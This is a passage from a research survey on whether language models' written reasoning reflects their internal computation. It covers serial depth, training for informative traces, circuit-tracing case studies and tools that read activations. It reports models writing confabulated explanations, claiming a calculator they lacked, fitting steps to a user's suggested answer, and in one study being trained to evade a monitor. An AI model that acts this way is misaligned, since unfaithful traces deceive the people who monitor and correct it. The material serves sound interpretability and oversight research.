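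They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of 3, because we can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

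One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies an activation function, for a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

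The total is 9. Opaque serial depth is the same measurement applied to a language model, except that the count restarts whenever the chain passes through something a person can read, such as a written token. A transformer that writes a 10,000-token trace therefore has about the same opaque serial depth as one that writes a single token after an equally long text.

For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of

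4370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens the model can read. At its maximum length this gives 4,490. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662, so it has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Larger networks mostly do more work in parallel, which doesn't help with problems in which each operation has to wait for the last. Under widely believed conjectures in computer science, such problems exist and include a general form of planning.

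If a problem needs more depth than the network has, some of the written text must carry intermediate results, so the trace can't be fully decorative unless the model guesses or remembers the answer. We can't tell from the numbers where that limit falls in practice, because they count single additions and multiplications of activations, and a step of reasoning may take a great many of these. The small iGSM model trained without traces could manage only about five operations on a word problem.

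Behavioural tests show the same kind of limit. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes an eleven-model replication of work by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required calculation, they wrote out the reasoning.

The argument shows that a model must rely on some of the text it writes, but not that it relies on the text's ordinary meaning. A model could pass results to later steps in a private code, like the program that adds 10 to every number it writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect readable steps mainly because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do.

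### How the limit moves

The limit depends partly on architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, activations of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For a network with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling d adds only 240.

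Depth has grown slowly in open models, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes its reasoning as text and has a depth above 17,000. Latent reasoning models could increase depth quickly, because they chain internal steps without writing readable text in between. If the network in the example took 100 latent steps before writing a word, its depth would be about 516,000.

The result also depends on what we count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces a block of text by revising all of it several times. Its depth is about 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if people can understand the intermediate versions, and 28.6 times if they can't. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text, even if later training has made the trace hard to understand. This definition lets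 developers calculate the depth before training starts, but low depth doesn't guarantee a clear trace.

Models can also learn to do more with the depth they have. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity equals 2 to the power L/n, where L is the total loss in bits over n tokens, so a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also improved models' ability to reason without written steps. In December 2026, draganover gathered further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that this ability correlates with lower perplexity.

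A model may therefore write a step without needing it, even if its predecessor did need it. The newer model probably doesn't have to be much deeper for this to happen. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Astra's traces are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but part of it could be that Astra is deeper than its immediate predecessors. Some reports describe it as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing a token.

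These findings also affect how we read the older tests. When an inserted error doesn't change a new model's answer, the model may be correcting the error more reliably or doing the whole calculation internally. Making the problems harder until the model can't solve them without a written trace would distinguish these explanations better than repeating the test on school arithmetic.

### Training for traces that matter

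Developers can also use tests like these as a training signal. Yu and colleagues, for example, made answers depend more on the trace by rewarding that dependence directly. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter method. It rewards a model for writing traces from which it can predict the answer without seeing the question, so the trace has to contain everything the answer needs. This training improved accuracy on GSM8K and made answers more sensitive to edits to the trace than those of a model that could still see the question.

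This makes the answer depend on the trace, but does not guarantee that the trace is faithful. A model that recognises the baker's problem can write "the answer is 16", or add a calculation that it never carried out, and the answer will follow from the text in both cases. The method controls how the model gets from the trace to the answer, but not how it produces the trace.

Counterfactual simulation training, a method from 2026, goes further by altering the question. It rewards a trace if a second model can use it to predict how the first would answer the altered version, such as one without a misleading hint. A trace that leaves out the hint leads to a wrong prediction and loses the reward. This encourages the model to mention the causes that the alterations test, but the model can still leave out others.

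Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that needs no second model and no labels. It is based on the mutual information between the trace T and the output A:

I(T; A) = H(A) − H(A | T)

Mutual information measures how much the trace reduces our uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, and the trace always reveals which it will do, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the trace reads the same in both cases, the mutual information is 0.

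The researchers first tried this training on three kinds of model whose traces had become less informative because the models had been trained to shorten them, trained to evade a monitor, or fine-tuned on artificial documents. Afterwards, monitors could learn more from the traces in all three cases. In models without such damage, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

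*Monitorability Is Trainable* does not test whether the trace fully describes the model's internal computation, and the reward doesn't require it to. The earlier criterion for confabulation concerns what a trace reveals about the computation once we know the answer. A trace written to justify a settled answer can reveal that answer perfectly and earn the full reward without revealing anything about how the model found it. Revealing the answer may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model is about to do something harmful.

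## Evidence of multi-step computation inside the network

To judge whether a trace reports a model's computation, researchers first have to find that computation. Probes for the final answer don't go far enough, because they show when the answer becomes readable but not how the network reached it. Better evidence concerns an intermediate result in a model that answers without writing any steps. In the baker's problem, three findings together would show that the network computes 36 rolls on its way to 16:

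1. Researchers can locate 36 in the activations before the model answers.
2. The number changes correctly with the question. If the baker fills 4 trays, it becomes 48.
3. Replacing it changes the answer to match. If researchers put 48 in place of 36 while the question still has 3 trays, the model answers 28.

A network could pass the first two tests and still retrieve 16 from memory, so only the third shows that it uses the number. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's hidden states rather than in its text. But Wang treats results from probes alone as only suggestive, and gives most weight to experiments that change one thing while holding the amount of computation fixed.

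### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model writes "Austin". It could get there by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have learned that Dallas and Austin often appear together.

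Single neurons usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model, a second network that approximates Claude's computation with 30 million "features". A feature is often active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. The graph is a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

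In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers then asked about Oakland instead of Dallas and found California features in place of the Texas ones. When they went back to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The Texas step therefore passes all three tests.

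The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used this associative shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms like these in almost every prompt they examined. This makes it harder to show that one route is necessary, because the other may still produce the answer when researchers switch the first one off.

A medical example had a similar hidden step. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested decreased appetite instead, which would point to a gallbladder problem. After its original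 answer, Claude had explained that the symptoms suggested preeclampsia, so its explanation included a concept that had influenced the answer.

In another case, an expected intermediate step was missing. When prompted to join the first letters of four words, Claude wrote "BOMB". The graph showed separate features promoting individual letters, but the network never combined them into a representation of the word before writing it. Claude reacted to the word's meaning only later in the response. A correct output can therefore seem to come from a concept that the network had not yet represented.

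### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. It uses two pathways in parallel:

- A rough pathway estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- A precise pathway finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

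The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct answer is the nearest number ending in 5. For an estimate of 92, that is 95.

When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, and neither pathway carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The model describes the school method because most written explanations do.

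Claude's explanation is partly right, because the precise pathway does combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate and adds a step the researchers did not find. To test whether the explanation is confabulated in the sense used here, they would have to make Claude reach 95 another way, such as from memory, and see whether it still described carrying the 1. They did not try this, but Claude probably would still describe carrying the 1.

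This case also shows that heuristics and computation are not opposites. The link from 6 and 9 to a final 5 is a memorised association, and "near 36 plus near 60 is near 92" is a rule of thumb. Together they still add correctly. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers:

(10a + 6) + (10b + 9) = 10(a + b + 1) + 5

A table of 100 pairs of digits covers the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The association between the word "left" and subtraction is not guaranteed to hold for every problem. The relevant tests are whether an association holds for every input and whether the network combines it with whatever else the problem requires.

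Claude also uses the same association outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the network uses this feature to find the last digit.

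The network can also use an intermediate result without writing it. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 plus 5 made the model more likely to write 9. But other features indicated that a multiplication remained, and the model used the 9 in that step and correctly answered 27.

A faithful explanation of the first sum would be that the answer is about 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95. This explanation describes a heuristic, but it would describe the computation better than the textbook method does.

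### Three written solutions

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to check steps that Claude wrote before its final answer.

| Value Claude needed | What it wrote | What the graph indicated |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct value | It found the square root of 64 |
| cos 23423 | A value that it said came from a calculator | It guessed |
| cos 23423, with a suggested final answer of 4 | 0.8, to be multiplied by 5 | It divided 4 by 5 |

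The square root step is faithful because the graph contains the calculation that the text describes. The claim in the second row is false because Claude had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any other calculation.

In the third row, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply by 5, so it needed a cosine of 4 / 5 = 0.8 to reach 4. When the researchers suppressed features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude consistently wrote steps that led to the new one. They also varied the suggested answer in the square root problem, where Claude always found that √64 is 8, although it sometimes reconsidered first.

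This is direct evidence that a model can write steps to fit an answer it already has, which the timing experiments could only suggest. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 happens to be close. The written step would look the same if Claude had calculated the cosine and rounded it.

Working backwards can also be a sensible method, and planning a line from its last word is a normal way to write a rhyme. Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model rewrote the second line so that it led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The earlier experiments on word problems left open whether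 short solutions show planning, but here changing the planned word changed the text before it. The cosine step differed from this planning because it presented a number taken from the user's answer as the result of a calculation.

### What the circuit method can miss

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even in these cases, they estimate that they found a small fraction of what the network was doing. The case studies show that these mechanisms exist in one model from 2024, but not how often they occur.

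The replacement model reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, so the graphs contain "error nodes" that account for the difference but have no interpretation. The model also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. For example, the researchers could show how Claude used the suggested answer of 4, but not why it attended to that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have done something they couldn't see when asked for cos(23423), such as favouring values near 1 or −1 because cosines are often close to those. Their failure to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding one would be.

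The interventions can also be unnatural. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength. The method guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in the layers it holds fixed, so changes in the model's actual answer, such as the one from Austin to Sacramento, are more convincing evidence.

### Two-hop questions with rare pairs

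The Dallas question can't show how often models combine facts, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin. The same problem arises if we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. Johansson was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, but a model could answer "the United States" just because she is American. Ryan Gosling would make a better test because he was born in 1980, when the Games were in Moscow, and few texts connect him with the Soviet Union.

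To control for co-occurrence, researchers can search a large sample of training text and drop every question whose first entity and answer appear in the same document. They also need to drop questions that a model could get right by giving the most common answer. The model should be able to recall separately the two facts each question combines, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that it couldn't recall one of them.

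In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied how language models process prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires the model to identify Stevie Wonder. They tested whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the network recall Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall made it use what it knew about his mother.

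For some types of fact, the network used this route in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but not at using that result.

Invented facts give the tightest control because no earlier text can contain them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could combine an invented fact learned through fine-tuning with a real one. For instance, a model might learn that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then name the person who created Kevin's favourite language. Kevin and that person had never appeared together, so a correct answer must come from combining the facts. But the models failed when both facts were invented, so how a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use the fact in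 an internal step.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested newer models on questions that combine loosely related facts the models had already learned. A typical question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Each question template has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. This design makes shortcuts unlikely, although Greenblatt did not search a training corpus for them.

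| Model, answering without written steps | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The results for Opus 4 and Gemini are from prompts with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300). Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning still inflated Gemini's scores. No model did much better than chance on four hops.

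Opus 4 also did better on two-hop questions about better-known facts, reaching 52%, but Gemini did slightly worse on those than on questions about lesser-known facts.

The hard part seems to be using one result to look up another. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to recall two numbers and add them, but only 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The network can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

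*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned off to separate the difficulty of chaining facts from that of recalling them. When the prompt contained all the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, every model answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops. When the models had to recall the facts, accuracy was 37–64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more hops, although they knew every fact separately. These networks can chain several steps internally, but much less reliably with facts from memory.

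Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of those other people. No 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The same models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the year directly.

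Allen-Zhu concludes that this ability emerges late in training and at large scale. But a model can learn internal steps much earlier if its training requires them. The much smaller iGSM model trained without traces performed about five operations.

Networks can also fail after completing the first step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that a model may retrieve the linking entity correctly, but its later layers often don't use it. One possible reason is that each token passes through the layers only once. If the network identifies Stevie Wonder in a late layer, the layers that could have recalled his mother may have already run. Writing "Stevie Wonder" sends the name back through all the layers. When a model can't answer a two-hop question directly, its final answer is therefore likely to depend on the written name.

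### Do latent reasoning models need their latent steps?

Latent reasoning models can also send a result back to the first layer, but as a vector instead of a word. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on GPT-2 Small and on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Every model took six latent steps before answering.

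The researchers first stopped the latent reasoning early. On two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. On average, they needed at most 4% of their latent steps to reach their final answer, while comparable models with written traces needed 47–98% of theirs. Replacing every latent vector with an average from other problems changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

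The benefit of latent reasoning on these datasets apparently came from training on correct traces, not from the extra steps at test time. With GPT-2, Coconut solved 98.0% of ProsQA problems, compared with 76.0% for a separate model trained to answer directly, but only Coconut had learned from correct traces. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one model on the same data to answer both with and without latent steps, it scored 94.2% either way.

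Coconut's developers had suggested that its latent steps search several paths at once. These results don't rule out such a search, but they show that the models don't need it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found a surface cue that solves every PrOntoQA problem. These puzzles place a character in a hierarchy of invented categories, such as "vumpus" and "lorpus". Choosing the category that the text mentions most often at each fork leads to the correct answer. A model could therefore solve the puzzles by counting words instead of using logic, though the researchers did not test whether the models do this.

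In contrast, on arithmetic problems adapted from GSM8K, replacing the latent vectors with averages lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points. At least some of these vectors must therefore contain information about the particular problem.

The researchers read each vector by applying the logit lens and listing the ten most probable tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The table shows what they could read from Coconut, in order. The seventh reading comes from the position just after the six latent steps.

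| Reading | Relevant numbers in the top ten | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Crosswords, and minutes for each |
| 2 | 30 (first place) | 10 × 3 |
| 3 | None | – |
| 4 | 5, 8 | Minutes for each sudoku, and sudokus |
| 5 | 40 (first place) | 5 × 8 |
| 6 | 30 | The first result again |
| 7 | 70 (first place) | 30 + 40 |

The vectors contained numbers but rarely operators such as "×", so the multiplication is an inference from the numbers and their order.

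A program then searched for complete traces in which every number came before the result that depends on it. The program could take starting numbers from the question if they weren't in the vectors, and it found a complete trace for 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. When all the numbers had to come from the vectors, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to 8–17% for the other three models, because those models mostly stored results and not the numbers that went into them.

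Chance doesn't explain the matches, because when the researchers looked for traces from five other problems of the same length, they found at least one only 2–8% of the time. But longer solutions were harder to recover. For Coconut on GPT-2, the recovery rate fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones.

The program also found a correct trace for 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The vectors contained 40 and then, further down the list, the correct answer of 60. But the model answered 140, as if it had added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

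### Checking a decoded step by changing the question

This search requires a known solution, so it can only confirm steps that the researchers already expect. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method to generate calculations that could produce a decoded number and then test them. In their example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, so the total is (22 + 17) × 10 = 390.

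In one CODI model, the third reading was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers changed one number in the question at a time and compared the new reading with the new result of each calculation.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
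| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits every row. The researchers count a trace as verified if every step passes a set number of three such checks. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one check, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. They found verified traces much less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. The method covered only 460 problems, whose numbers were all different and each fitted into a single token.

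This check, the second of the three tests at the start of this section, shows that the decoded number changes with the question. It doesn't show that the model uses that number to reach the answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. The medals problem offers weak evidence that the model uses it. After 5 became 6, the next result should have been 22 + 16 = 38, but the decoded number was 40 and the model answered 400. The model may have multiplied the mistaken 40 by 10, but a single earlier error could also have caused both wrong numbers.

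A decoded trace can also be misleading about the order of the steps. In the original version of the problem, 39 was already the top number in the second reading, before 17 appeared in the third, but the assembled trace starts with 17 and then adds 22 to get 39. The quantities are right, but the network may have found the sum before the difference became readable, or without using it.

Changing a model's latent vectors tests whether the model uses them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues that replaced activations in a CODI model and confirmed that the model needed the intermediate results. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that latent vectors guide the answer and that the early ones are critical.

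The figures support a weaker claim. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Adjusting an early vector to make the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%, but the adjustment could have pushed the model towards that answer without altering any step of its reasoning. Transplanting all the latent vectors from one problem into another is a better test. It changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting a written trace changed 95.0%.

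Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of the latent transplants shifted the model towards the other problem's answer. But we would expect about half to do so if the transplants had no real effect and shifts in either direction were equally likely. In this experiment, the model's answer depended far more on a written trace than on the latent vectors meant to replace it.

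## Models trained to report another model's hidden reasoning

A researcher who uses the logit lens to find 30, 40 and 70 in a model's latent vectors still has to work out how the numbers are related. Activation readers are language models that describe activations in full sentences, and they also work on ordinary models that answer without writing any steps. But a reader has been trained on many worked solutions, so it can write a convincing account that does not come from the activations.

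### How the readers work

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model that researchers want to study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned such copies to answer questions about the target's activations. A prompt for the oracle might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds a place for one activation. At each of these places, in an early layer, the researchers add a vector v from the target to the oracle's own activations h:

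h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. The oracle then processes the prompt as usual, and training raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

The training set had about 1 million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The rest were questions about properties of the text, such as its sentiment, or about instructions that the target had received. The researchers could check all these answers against the text. The oracle was not trained to report the steps the target took to solve a problem, so it can do that only if its skill at these other tasks carries over.

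A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe this method, which they developed at Anthropic. It uses two models that both start from the target. The verbalizer receives a single activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

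L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6.

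An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off passages at random places and asked Claude, which saw only the text, what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

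Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true, or even readable. It only has to help the reconstructor.

### Recovering the problem and writing the usual steps

Suppose the target has read the baker's problem and is about to answer. Its activations contain a lot of information about the text, including the 3 trays, the 12 rolls on each and the 20 rolls sold. A reader that recovers those details can solve the problem itself. Its report T then follows roughly

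P(T | h) ≈ Σ_q P(q | h) × P(T | q)

where q runs over the problems that the target might have read. The activations tell the reader which problem it was, and the reader writes the steps that usually go with it. The target's computation does not appear on the right-hand side. The reader would write "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 20 = 16." whether the target multiplied, remembered the answer or was about to give a wrong one. By the interventional criterion set out at the start, that report is confabulated, yet anyone who marks it against the standard solution will give it full marks.

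Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether existing tests could detect this. The tests ask for simple facts, such as the currency of a country the target has just read about. They compared a reader trained on activations with a model that saw only the text. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave its reconstruction to an ordinary model. These are the averages over six types of fact for Llama 3.1 8B.

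| What the answering model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The target's activations | 64% |
| The original text, without activations | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 64% |

A test that a model can pass without being given any activations can't show that a reader has found anything beyond the text. Equal scores don't prove that the reader works by reconstructing the text, however, and the reader did somewhat better than the third method on two types of question about athletes.

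Millicent Li and colleagues built a test using invented people. They trained the target model on facts about each person, then gave it a prompt with only the person's name. The reader model had never learned the facts, so it had to find them in the target's activations. It did little better than chance. When the reader knew something that the target didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge.

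Karvonen and colleagues had more success with their own version of this test. Their oracles named facts such as an invented person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recover some information about the target's knowledge, but they are hard to rely on because they are wrong 65% to 86% of the time.

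*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 ICML paper, calls the recovery of nearby text "text inversion" and describes three tasks where it can't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

- **Arithmetic:** The oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote it. It gave the same few numbers again and again, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
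- **Flattery:** A hint about the user's preference had changed the target's answer, but the target's trace never mentioned the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell such traces from ordinary ones.
- **Missing information:** The target worked on either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact, such as the width of a swimming pool. The oracle received activations from identical phrases in the two traces. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

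The oracles did better when asked why a reasoning model was about to change direction. To find out how, the researchers altered the earlier reasoning but kept the tokens where the oracle was reading the same. In one trace that checked 17 × 23 = 391, they replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" had appeared just before the point where it was reading. Most of its correct answers after such edits also repeated a nearby keyword.

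### Competition maths without written steps

The most direct test of whether readers can report hidden reasoning used about 900 fairly easy competition maths problems. In 2026, researchers had several open models answer these immediately, without written steps, and looked for signs of a solution method in the readers' descriptions. They tested autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which read the activation at the last position before the answer, and an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description five times.

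The targets, Gemma and Llama, solved only 15% and 18% of the problems this way, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest. Each model solved 45 of those.

| What the description contains | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The target's answer, as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
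| At least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions was for a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant numbers. But only 7 of Gemma's 45 correct answers had descriptions resembling a chain of thought, and descriptions of the Qwen2.5 model were almost useless.

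The difference between right and wrong answers has two possible explanations. A target that answers correctly may be more likely to have carried out coherent steps, which the reader then reports. It is also easier to invent steps that lead to a correct answer than to an arbitrary wrong one. The table can't show which is right.

When the researchers gave the oracle activations from the problem text, it could reliably write fluent solutions that ended in the correct answer. It seemed to do so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. The target might have had some of the right steps and failed at the end, but then the oracle must have supplied the rest itself.

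In another setup, the target wrote a row of x's before its answer, and the oracle received only the activations from that stretch. One problem asked how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The oracle described pairing eight people into four couples and correctly calculated 8! / (2⁴ × 4!) = 105. In another problem, 128 students form teams of at most eight, and the target correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and got 4. The automatic graders, which all scored without reasoning first, gave this description top marks for coherence, although it described a different problem with a different answer.

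### The soup-can test

An autoencoder can have a good FVE on ordinary text and still miss the details of one calculation. The researchers measured this with the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − FVE:

FVU = (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean)

A value of 0 is perfect, and a value above 1 is worse than making the same guess every time. All the vectors have the same length, so they differ only in direction.

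One problem asks how many cans of tomato soup at 24 cents each John can buy for $1.00. The researchers varied the price and calculated the FVU over these variants alone. All three autoencoders scored above 1, meaning their reconstructions were less accurate than the average direction for the soup problems, which contains no information about any particular variant's price.

For example, suppose guessing the mean activation gives an error of 1 on ordinary text, and an autoencoder reduces it to 0.3, for an FVE of 0.7. The soup problems are nearly identical, so guessing their own mean might give an error of only 0.2. If the autoencoder's error is still 0.3, its FVU on these problems is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

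A noisy description can still contain some information. Gemma's autoencoder responded to the change in price, Qwen's apparently did not, and Llama's was somewhere in between. But at this level of reconstruction accuracy, a number in the description may not be the number the target used.

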